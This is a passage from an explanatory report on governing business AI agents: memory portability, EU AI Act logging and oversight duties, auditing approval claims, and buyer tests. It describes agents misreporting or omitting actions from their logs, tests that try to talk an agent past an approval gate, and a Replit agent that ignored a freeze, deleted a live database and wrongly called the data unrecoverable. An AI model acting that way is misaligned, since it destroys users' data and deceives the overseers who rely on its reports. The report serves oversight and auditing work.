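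Rollback is less selective because it restores the whole memory to an earlier date. If someone planted a note on 3 March and the shop noticed on 20 March, going back to 2 March removes the note and everything derived from it, along with more than two weeks of sound notes. That loss is justified when nobody can tell how far the damage spread. Rollback doesn't reverse payments, so the shop still needs the log to find the ones it should check. When a customer asks for their personal data to be erased, the shop also has to erase it from old versions of the memory.

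### Attempts to make memory portable

Some vendors already offer tools for moving memory. The Data Transfer Initiative, in *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026), reports that users can import and export memory in Claude and can usually download their chat histories from other services, and that Google offers guidance for bringing such data into Gemini. It calls this progress "inconsistent and very incomplete". A chat history is easy to locate and describe, but the material that shapes an agent's behaviour is richer, and it is much less clear where it all is. A year of the shop's conversations would contain most of what its agent had learned, but a new agent would have to learn it again from the transcripts.

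Several groups want a common format for agent memory. Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia proposed one on behalf of the software company MacPaw in *Memory Belongs to the User* (July 2026). They complain that people cannot move this memory between vendors or prove that a vendor has deleted it. Claude's export tool weakens the first complaint, but the second is harder to answer.

The World Wide Web Consortium's *Call for Participation in AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group* (2026) opened a group on agent memory to members on 3 June. Within its first year, the group aims to publish a catalogue of uses, guidance for exchanging memory between two independent systems, and tests that show whether a system conforms. The underlying protocol would encrypt and sign each unit of memory and issue receipts that outsiders could check. To erase a unit, a system would destroy the unit's encryption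 key, leave a marker in its place and block the same content from returning. These features would help with tampering and deletion but not with planted notes, because an agent would sign false notes too.

The W3C AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group's *Charter* (2026) allows it to publish reports but not W3C standards. Its chair, Russell Jackson, also maintains SAIHM, an implementation of the protocol on which the group's work depends. He discloses this and stresses that the group is open to every vendor. The protocol was a draft in an IETF side channel for independent submissions, but Jackson has announced on W3C's *AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group* page that the editor released it from the queue. The editor advised taking the work to the IETF proper, where engineers met in July to discuss whether to form a working group on agent protocols. A business choosing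 a vendor this year can't count on a standard from either the W3C group or the IETF.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the note-taking company Notion signed an open letter, *Interoperable Context* (2026), on 7 December. They promise to support standards that let customers reuse documents, instructions and "skills" (packaged procedures) with any agent. But they exclude "conversation histories, memories, personalization, and other internal states", which they think it is reasonable for an agent or platform not to share.

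Under those terms, the shop could take its refund policy to a new vendor, along with any procedures its staff had written as skills. Nothing in the letter guarantees that it could also take the note on cracked kettles, or any habit the agent had picked up by itself. Some of this is reasonable, since a person may not want one assistant to pass on to another what they told it in confidence. But the letter doesn't distinguish between keeping a memory from other companies' agents and keeping it from the customer.

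Microsoft's signature is striking, given Nadella's warning about the knowledge that customers give away. Fortune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns enterprises* (2026) quotes his July post: "Every correction is distilled into institutional know-how." An agent's memory is one of the main places where those corrections are stored.

A rival letter, also titled *Interoperable Context* (2026), appeared almost at once. Steph Ango of Obsidian, a note-taking app that stores notes as ordinary files, wrote it, and the makers of several similar tools signed it. It argues that customers don't own their work if they need an account or a vendor's permission to move it, and that open file formats such as plain text already solve the problem. The developer Reece (2026), in *Interoperable Context*, likes the spirit of Ango's letter but thinks it dismisses interfaces too quickly, because someone who works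 mostly from a phone can't rely on a folder of local files. In his view, the problem is interfaces that developers need approval to use.

Ango's letter is the more useful of the two for the shop, which can act on it without waiting for anyone. With a nightly export to text files, the shop would still have its notes after a dispute with the vendor. But no file format can supply the missing reasons behind those notes.

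*Memory should be sovereign, and measurable* (Downes, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has drafted a standard form on which developers describe how a memory system works, so that buyers can compare systems as they compare cars. A completed form would help the shop ask better questions, although the vendor would still supply the answers.

### Rehearsing the exit

The shop can find out whether it could leave by trying to, preferably during a trial period.

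The shop should ask for an export of every note in the agent's memory as text, with its date and source, and check that it includes a few notes the shop knows about. It should also record how long the export took and whether anyone at the vendor had to help.

The rehearsal involves loading the agent's memory into a second system, which can be another vendor's agent or an open harness. This system should have no access to real payments or outgoing email. Customers' details should first be removed or replaced with invented ones, because otherwise the rehearsal would give another company personal data.

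To test the imported memory, the manager picks perhaps twenty past cases where she is sure of the right answer, including several that depend on something the old agent had learned. She gives them to the old agent, the new agent with an empty memory, and the new agent with the imported memory. Suppose they get 18, 11 and 16 right. The import has made up five of the seven cases by which the new agent trailed the old one. Without the empty-memory run, the shop might credit the import with all 16, when the new agent could get 11 right without it. Agents don't give the same answer every time, so each case needs several attempts. One case should involve an expired rule, like the one about mugs, to see whether the new agent still applies it.

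**The shop then confirms that the first vendor has deleted the memory.** In a rehearsal it should use a trial account, and in a real departure it should wait until the new agent has passed the previous step and the shop has a backup. Before deleting anything, the shop gives the old agent a distinctive fact to remember, such as the code of a product that doesn't exist. After the deletion, it asks for the code in a new conversation and tries to export the memory again. If the code turns up, the deletion failed. If it doesn't, the agent has probably stopped using the memory, but copies may remain in backups or logs that customers can't inspect. For those, the shop has to rely on a written statement from the vendor listing what it has kept, why, and the date by which it will be deleted.

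## What laws and standards require

No general law in force in the EU, the UK or the US requires an ordinary business such as the kitchenware shop to put an approval gate on its agent, keep an append-only log or own the agent's memory. Some sectors have binding rules, and the EU will soon require logs and human oversight for certain uses of AI. Vendors may cite these laws alongside draft standards and voluntary guidance, but a regulator can fine a business only for breaking the law. Voluntary guidance is not binding, even when a government writes it. Draft standards can still change, and finished ones usually bind only those who adopt them or sign a contract that requires them.

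### Which agents count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law on AI systems in general, but its logging and oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Annex III covers uses in eight areas, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

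The refund agent is in neither group. An agent that ranked job applicants for the shop, or decided which customers could pay by instalments, would probably be in the second. The Act can also apply to a business outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends mostly on the purpose its vendor intends for it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes that use. This could affect many agents, because vendors often sell them as general office assistants.

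A deployer can also take on the vendor's duties. If the shop screened applicants with an agent sold only for customer service, it would be changing the agent's intended purpose and could become the agent's "provider", the Act's term for the company that develops a system or puts it on the market.

Splitting work among several AI agents doesn't avoid the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that if several agents supply data to a system that makes decisions, the draft guidelines treat the whole arrangement as one system. Human involvement doesn't change the classification, even if a manager approves every rejection.

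The Act makes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as one that only converts applications into a common format. The exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people, and a vendor that relies on it must document why. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

### Logs and how long to keep them

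Four articles of the Act directly concern approvals and logs. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the vendor's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring during use.

Article 12 lists specific log fields only for systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for recruitment agents, so it doesn't expressly require their logs to show who approved a rejection.

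Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains, outside checkpoints or any other protection against tampering. Another article requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter how they work, but that doesn't cover a vendor rewriting its own log.

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the vendor's duty to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives a matching duty for deployers. Both duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

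Suppose a retailer in the EU uses a recruitment agent whose log exists only on the vendor's servers. The retailer has no log under its control, so it has nothing to keep. If the vendor deletes the log after six months, an applicant who complains in the eighth month may find no record of the decision. The vendor's instructions must, where relevant, describe how deployers can collect and store logs, but a retailer that wants its own copy should require one in the contract.

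A regulator's order, like a court's, can override a vendor's promise to delete a customer's data. Amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) let the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep any data and documents it needs to check compliance. With some exceptions, the office supervises AI systems whose vendor also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

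### What the law means by human oversight

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk AI systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action in advance. For some systems, a trained observer with a stop button might be enough. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

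Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A worker with no power to refuse a request wouldn't qualify. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

Article 14 requires vendors to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest demand. Flawed advice misled even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. The article sets no minimum share of bad actions that a reviewer must catch, so a manager could be well trained and fully aware of the bias yet stop only one bad action in seven.

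Since February 2025 the AI Act has required all deployers, including those whose systems aren't high-risk, to address their staff's understanding of AI. The July 2026 regulation softened this duty, so deployers must support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

The other comes from data protection law. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and where it permits them it often gives the person a right to human intervention. Refusing a £45 refund probably isn't significant enough, but refusing credit can be. Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The test in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is similarly whether there was "meaningful human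 involvement". These rules come closer than Article 14 to ruling out rubber-stamping, but they only apply to decisions about people, so they wouldn't cover an agent that sends a supplier the wrong price list.

### Two views of the EU delay

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later, less than a week before the first of these duties were due to start.

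The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that countries had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. Late standards are a serious problem for vendors because Article 12 requires a log but specifies little about its content. A vendor that had to comply in August would have had to guess what to record, and might have had to rebuild its system when the standard appeared, an expense small vendors are least able to afford.

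The delay means that for another 16 months, a business can use a recruitment agent without any duty under Articles 12, 14 or 26 to keep the agent's logs or appoint a competent overseer. Once those duties apply, a business that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The cut-off was 2 August 2026 but now moves with the new dates. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Vendors often replace the model inside an agent, and an exempt agent can stay exempt only if the new model doesn't count as a significant change.

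National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses not to treat the regulation as a "broad pause", since it postpones only part of the AI Act. The case for delay is also weaker for deployers than for vendors, because a deployer can appoint a competent person and keep a log for six months without waiting for a technical standard.

### Stricter rules in finance

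Financial firms have been subject to detailed record-keeping rules for decades. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep some records for three years and others for six. In 2022, the SEC amended the rule to let brokers choose between storage that nobody can rewrite or erase and a system with a complete audit trail. The trail must show who changed or deleted a record and when, and must allow someone to recreate the original.

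The rule applies whether a person or an AI agent wrote the record. If a broker's AI agent emails a client about a trade, the broker has to keep the email. The rule comes much closer to requiring an append-only log than Article 12 does.

Some financial rules also require approval in advance. FINRA, the industry body overseeing US brokers, generally requires a qualified senior person to approve written material before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Smaller mailings need supervision but not individual approval. A threshold based on how many people a mistake could reach makes sense for agents too.

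Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs of their high-risk AI systems as part of the records that EU financial law already requires.

### Voluntary guidance and unfinished standards

Singapore's framework, unlike the AI Act, is written specifically for agents, but it is voluntary. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The new version adds controls and logging to its list of an agent's core components, alongside the model, tools and memory. The log should cover actions, decisions and interactions across all these components. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent's work at scale, so it limits approval to significant points.

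IMDA helped to organise the Singapore Consensus, but Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The third, auditability, falls under design and development, so a business should plan its records before it puts an agent to work. The tenth, human oversight, falls under operation and monitoring. The report warns that the practices behind the principles vary in maturity, and that those for multi-agent systems are among the least settled.

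The joint guidance from CISA and its foreign counterparts is also advisory, as is the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of security risks that the nonprofit OWASP published in December 2025. Its entry on tool misuse recommends that a human confirm high-impact actions. According to Zhao, it also recommends logging the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email.

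NIST, the US standards agency, announced an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026, but its relevant drafts cover only part of the problem. AI 300-1, a first public draft from July, offers templates for documenting models and datasets, and leaves documentation of whole systems to future work. Zhao finds no defined place in the templates for an approval gate, because a gate is part of the system around the model. AI 200-2, a second draft from August, covers the evaluation of AI systems.

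The IETF draft by Kasselman and co-authors, now called *AI Identity Management System*, contains some of the firmest language on logs, including "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". But "MUST" in an IETF draft applies only to people who choose to implement the draft, and it creates no legal duty. The draft also leaves each business to write its own policies and decide what counts as complying with them.

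Two draft standards deal directly with logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logs for AI systems, entered its final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September. It could matter more in law, because if the EU lists it in the Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Vendors could still comply in another way, but they would have to show that their method meets those requirements.

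| Document | Date | Legal force | Approval | Logging | Data control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted 2024; high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding | Effective oversight, but seldom approval in advance | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Each company keeps the logs it controls |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Amended 2022 | Binding on US brokers | Left to other rules | Records nobody can alter, or a full audit trail | Records remain the broker's property |
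| Singapore's framework, version 1.5 | May 2026 | Voluntary | At significant points | A core component of an agent | Limits on what the agent can reach |
| Singapore Consensus, companion report | July 2026 | Expert advice | Human oversight is a principle | Auditability is a principle | Ownership isn't a principle |
| OWASP's agentic top ten | December 2025 | Voluntary | For high-impact actions | Should include key arguments | Protects memory from attack |
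| NIST AI 300-1 | July 2026 | Draft of voluntary guidance | No defined field | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| IETF identity draft | September 2026 | Draft of a voluntary standard | Needs a verifiable grant | Must be tamper-evident | Limits access to audit records and how long they last |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Near completion, August and September 2026 | Drafts of voluntary standards | Not their main subject | Their main subject | Not their main subject |

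### Which records, and who writes them

Zhao finds that the laws and drafts he examined specify what a system should record or make possible, but not which records would settle a particular claim. A business could meet many of these requirements and still be unable to prove that a person approved every refund. Zhao was unable to read the two logging standards, which may fill part of this gap.

Who writes a log matters as much as which fields it contains. Article 12 allows a high-risk system to generate its own log and doesn't require a second writer, such as a payment provider or mail gateway, to keep a matching record. A vendor could therefore comply with a log that omits the disputed action. Zhao proposes future guidance under which each business would name a second writer for every important kind of action and routinely compare the two records. This would be easy for payments, which a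 bank already records, but harder for agents that work through ordinary user interfaces.

Ordinary logs may also miss how people exercised oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share high-risk work, logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough for Article 12, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from how someone carried out a review. The argument is sensible, but Article 12 doesn't clearly require the extra records, and tracing a manager's behaviour in detail would add to the workplace surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues worry about.

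The Commission has to publish guidelines on applying these articles, so some of the answers may come before December 2027. The guidelines could explain, for example, what an effective overseer needs to see or how many requests one person can reasonably review, but they can't add duties to the Act.

### Is data ownership a safety requirement?

Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't make ownership of data or agent memory a condition for using a high-risk system, and the ten principles in the Singapore Consensus's companion report don't include ownership. OWASP's list includes memory, but as something attackers can poison. In most safety texts that discuss it, control over data means limiting what the agent can access, which doesn't help a business leave its vendor.

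Requirements for data ownership and portability come mainly from procurement, such as GSA's proposed clause, and from competition policy, such as the EU's Data Act. Finance is an exception. The SEC requires an outside company that keeps a broker's records to acknowledge in writing that the records are the broker's property. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires their contracts with technology suppliers to provide for the return of data in an accessible format if the supplier fails or the contract ends. For critical work, the firm must also have a tested exit plan.

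These rules protect a regulator's access to records and a firm's ability to keep operating, both close to safety concerns. They weren't written with agent memory in mind, so a vendor might comply by returning notes that no other agent could use properly.

Article 26 of the AI Act supports treating portability as a matter of safety, because it requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system that appears to present a risk. A business whose recruitment records and working methods exist only in one vendor's agent will find it much harder to comply, and will be tempted to decide that the risk isn't serious.

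## How to test a firm's claim that its controls work

Vendors will make claims to the kitchenware shop such as "a person approves every external email", and the shop may make such claims to its own customers. Laws and draft standards don't specify which records would show whether such a claim is true. Zhao proposes a way to settle that before anyone looks at the records.

### Four things to fix in advance

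In this method, a claim about an agent is auditable if it specifies:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague to test, so it fails before anyone examines the logs. The idea of checking first whether a claim can be tested comes from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements, in which an outside professional gives an opinion on someone else's statement. Before accepting the work, the professional has to ask whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence can be obtained. Setting the claim's terms early, including the period it covers, also stops a firm that already knows about an unapproved email from choosing a period that leaves it out.

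An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that a genuine action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record. Nian and colleagues apply similar verdicts to single actions, but a claim about a whole month also needs evidence that no action is missing from the records.

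### A month of email

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao restates this as a claim about emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, which is that they all met version 3 of Zhao's model policy, P-7. The policy requires a person to have already approved a grant for that recipient and attachment. To test the claim, the auditor has the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

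The new claim is narrower than the old statement because it doesn't cover emails without attachments. An agent could paste a confidential price list into the body of a message without making the new claim false. A buyer should check what the rewording left out before relying on a verdict.

| Evidence | Finding | Claim about March |
|---|---|---|
| Settings only: the agent may email any address, and an approval step is switched on | Nothing about any email | Undecidable |
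| Email tx-19: a person approved a grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient at 10:02:15 | Complied | Still needs every other email |
| Email tx-23: somebody confirmed it in the chat window, but the server's complete log holds no grant | Broke the policy | Contradicted |
| Email tx-31: the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable | Can't be supported |
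| The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth | Can't be supported |

The first row is what a buyer usually sees in a sales demonstration. A settings page can show that an approval step exists, but it contains no record of what the agent sent.

Email tx-23 contradicts the claim because a click in the chat window isn't a grant. The user may still have wanted to send the email, and the verdict doesn't establish who is legally responsible for it.

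No surviving record contains a grant for email tx-31 either, but the grant may have been in the log that the firm lost during a storage migration, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate fault in record-keeping. This is fair to an honest firm, but it lets a dishonest one change a result from "contradicted" to "undecidable" by discarding the records that would prove a violation. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when records are incomplete. A buyer can settle this in the contract by treating an undecidable result as a failure whenever the vendor was responsible for keeping the missing record.

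In the last row, every signature in the agent's log is valid. The server holds no grant for the fourth email, so if the agent sent that email, it committed a second violation. The firm can't tell whether the agent sent it unless the gateway also records which program sent each message.

### Why one exception is enough

If a firm claims that its agent sends only approved emails, one unapproved email disproves the claim, but supporting it is much harder. Suppose an auditor has only the agent's log, which lists ten emails, all properly approved. The agent may have sent only those ten, or it may have sent an unapproved eleventh and left it out of the log. The log would be the same either way, so an auditor who wants never to give a wrong verdict must answer "undecidable".

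Zhao proves the general version of this. If an unapproved action could have happened without changing any of the independent records, those records can't support the claim. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their records, but never record an action that didn't happen.
- An independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records everything that passes through it, and the audited team can't alter or forge its records.
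- An approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder.
- A record described as complete contains every event of its kind for the period.

The first assumption is often false because agents sometimes report actions they never took, so an auditor should rely on the gateway for evidence that an email went out. The second is doubtful even in the example, because the firm's own IT and identity teams export the two independent logs, and an outside buyer has to trust those teams not to protect their colleagues. The third fails whenever a manager leaves her computer unlocked.

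Even if all four hold, an independent record isn't sufficient if the agent can send email by a route that bypasses the gateway. Some policies also can't be checked from log fields alone. For example, somebody has to read an email to judge whether it "discloses no identifying information". A grant also doesn't show what the approver understood. If a manager approved 1,000 emails without reading them, the record would correctly show that a person had approved each one, so the shop still needs planted requests to measure her attention.

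Zhao has not tested the method, and the March case includes no measurements. To test it properly, researchers would start with complete records containing known violations, delete some of the fields or logs, and sign the shortened log again. They would then measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they reported a violation that the evidence didn't establish, and how long each check took. The method's logic doesn't depend on such a trial, but a trial is needed to learn how much time the method takes. A small business may find it too slow to use on more than two or three important claims.

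### Tests a buyer can run

The shop can run most of the following tests in a trial account with test cards. It should write down what counts as a pass before it starts, and repeat the tests after major updates, because a new version of the harness can break a gate that used to work.

The simplest test is to request a gated action when nobody is available to approve it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the major agent platforms have converged on requiring that an agent be able to pause before a consequential action and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. The shop signs out every approver, asks the agent for a £250 refund, restarts the harness and waits until the request has timed out. It then checks the payment provider's record, since the agent's own message is weak evidence of what happened. The shop should also tell the agent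 that the manager has already agreed by phone, and ask it to issue the refund through the provider's website. Finally, the manager should approve a refund in the normal way, because a system that can't issue any refunds would pass the rest of the test.

A second test changes or repeats a refund request after approval. The manager approves £250 to one card, and the tester uses that approval to request £260, then £250 to a different card, then the approved refund twice. Only the approved £250 should be paid, and only once. With a hosted product, the shop probably can't alter a request on its way to the payment service, so it should ask the vendor to run the test while the shop watches the payment record. If the vendor refuses, the shop can't tell whether the claim is true and can reasonably count the refusal against the vendor.

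Next, the shop compares a month of the agent's log with the payment provider's records, in both directions, and does the same for email with the mail server's log. For every refund above £200, it also looks up the grant and checks that the approval came before the payment. The shop needs to set a rule for late items beforehand, because a refund issued on 31 March may not reach the statement until April. To test the comparison, the shop can have a colleague issue two small refunds by hand through the agent's account. If nobody notices that these refunds are missing from the agent's log, the comparison would also have missed real omissions.

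Software can match every refund to an approval, which is much better than checking a sample. If 47 out of 1,000 refunds lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would miss all 47 about one time in twenty.

The shop should also follow Zhao's advice to ask vendors who writes each log record and whether the shop, or an auditor it appoints, can obtain it. It can then request the complete log for an ordinary day two months ago and time the response. When a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", Zhao advises asking which record the agent doesn't write. The exit rehearsal is the equivalent test for the agent's memory.

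Vendors may offer a benchmark score instead, and the shop should ask what a trivial method would score on the same test. For example, Zhao's benchmark, CatchBench, uses 1,187 agent configurations from six sources to test whether a tool can spot agents with more permissions than they need. Zhao found that a set of five rules based on OWASP's guidance scored 0.654 out of 1. The trivial method of flagging every configuration scored 0.601, and did slightly better than the rules on two of the six sources.

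### What a certificate shows

Many vendors will answer these requests with a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over areas such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually several months to a year, and lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions.

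A Type 2 report is therefore good evidence about the controls it covers, but it may not cover the approval gate. The vendor may have launched the agent after the report's period ended, or the report may exclude the company that runs the model. The report may also list controls that customers have to operate themselves, such as choosing which actions need approval. The vendor's clean report does not protect a shop that never set up those approvals.

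An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside body has checked how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. It doesn't show that a particular agent waited for approval before sending an email.

The shop's own tests can't replace a professional audit, which covers things a customer can't inspect, such as how the vendor controls its staff's access. Zhao likewise says the three verdicts are not assurance opinions, and leaves aside sampling, the auditor's independence and how large an error has to be before it matters. It makes sense for the shop to read the audit report for the vendor's general security and to test the few claims about the agent that its business depends on.

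Auditors may also lack experience with agents. APRA, Australia's regulator of banks and insurers, reviewed large financial institutions in late 2025 and warned the whole industry in April 2026 that governance was not keeping pace with AI adoption, according to IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures* (2026). The law firm Thomsons reports in *From awareness to action* that APRA found systems for managing identity and access had not adjusted to non-human users. APRA expects firms' audit functions to be able to assess agents. Its findings are stronger evidence than a survey because its own supervisors examined the firms, but the findings cover only one industry in one country.

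### How many organisations have working controls

Surveys count the organisations that say they have controls, which may be very different from the number whose controls work. One of the more independent polls comes from ISACA (2026), a professional association that sells training in AI auditing but has no approval software to promote. It asked more than 3,400 people who work in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy how their organisations oversee AI:

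- 36% said people approve most AI-generated actions before execution.
- 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards.
- 11% said people intervene only when alerted to a possible problem.
- 20% didn't know.

The 36% would include a firm whose managers approved everything unread and exclude one that sensibly required approval only for irreversible actions, so it doesn't measure how many firms have working approval gates. The poll offers only rough proxies for the other two conditions, audit logs and data ownership. Of those polled, 43% were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 39% were confident in their organisation's data governance around AI.

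Academic surveys mostly cover people who build software. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, where respondents could report more than one approach, 30.8% reviewed an agent's changes step by step and 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. In the same survey, 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), it found that 68% of agents in live use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. That finding is a year old, and ten steps is a generous limit, since the shop's agent can refund a kettle in about four.

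Commercial surveys vary even more, partly because of their wording. SecurityBrief UK's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reports a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers another, apparently for the consultancy Avanade. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes one by VentureBeat, a technology news site. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* and EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) report results from Deloitte and EY, which sell advice on AI governance.

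| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 1,100 developers and technology professionals | 63% rarely or never let agents complete tasks on their own |
| Avanade (apparently) | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI, say it can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval |
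| VentureBeat, August 2026 | Organisations that deploy autonomous agents | 56% allow some changes to live systems without human review, or plan to within a year |
| Deloitte | 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries | 21% have a mature governance model for agents |
| EY, with Oxford Economics | 1,754 business and government leaders | 6% have monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents |

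The first two results can both be true, since a company may have software that can act alone but staff who rarely let it. VentureBeat's figure had been 75% a month earlier. Companies seldom change their release procedures that quickly, so some of the fall may reflect a change in who answered. EY's 6% is low partly because it requires three capabilities across most agents, none of which is an approval gate.

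Narrower survey questions measure the controls more directly. Another SecurityBrief UK article reports that 34% of respondents check an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action, while most rely on periodic reviews or on permissions granted at the start. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, asked in a survey what happens when an agent exceeds its permitted scope. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 38% require a person's approval, 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically.

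All these figures are self-reported, and confidence is a poor guide to whether a control works. *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* (IDM, 2026) reports an Osterman Research survey of 750 leaders responsible for data, security or AI. Of those "very confident" they could prevent unauthorised access to data through AI, 72% had had such an incident in the past year. People's jobs may also affect their answers. In EY's survey of senior leaders, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, while 56% of ISACA's respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system.

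Written policies are far more common than working controls. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, summarises another EY survey, of 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies. Of their companies, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% couldn't detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. Among the 91% piloting or deploying agents, 47% acknowledged that someone had bypassed governance to meet a deadline. Of the companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems. EY sells such reviews, but a buyer can use this finding without hiring EY, by asking the vendor what its last review found and what the vendor changed as a result.

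## Whether the three conditions are enough

An agent can harm a business even when all three controls pass every test, if it does something that none of them covers. Those involved in four incidents from 2025 and 2026 have described what happened in enough detail to check what each control did or could have done. The four aren't a representative sample of agents' work, because most concern software development, and approvals that prevent disasters rarely make the news.

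### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs applications. The agent could change his application's live database directly. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, then told him the records were unrecoverable. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

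Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, like the one Yue gave the agent that emptied her inbox. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. Neither remedy requires a person to approve individual actions.

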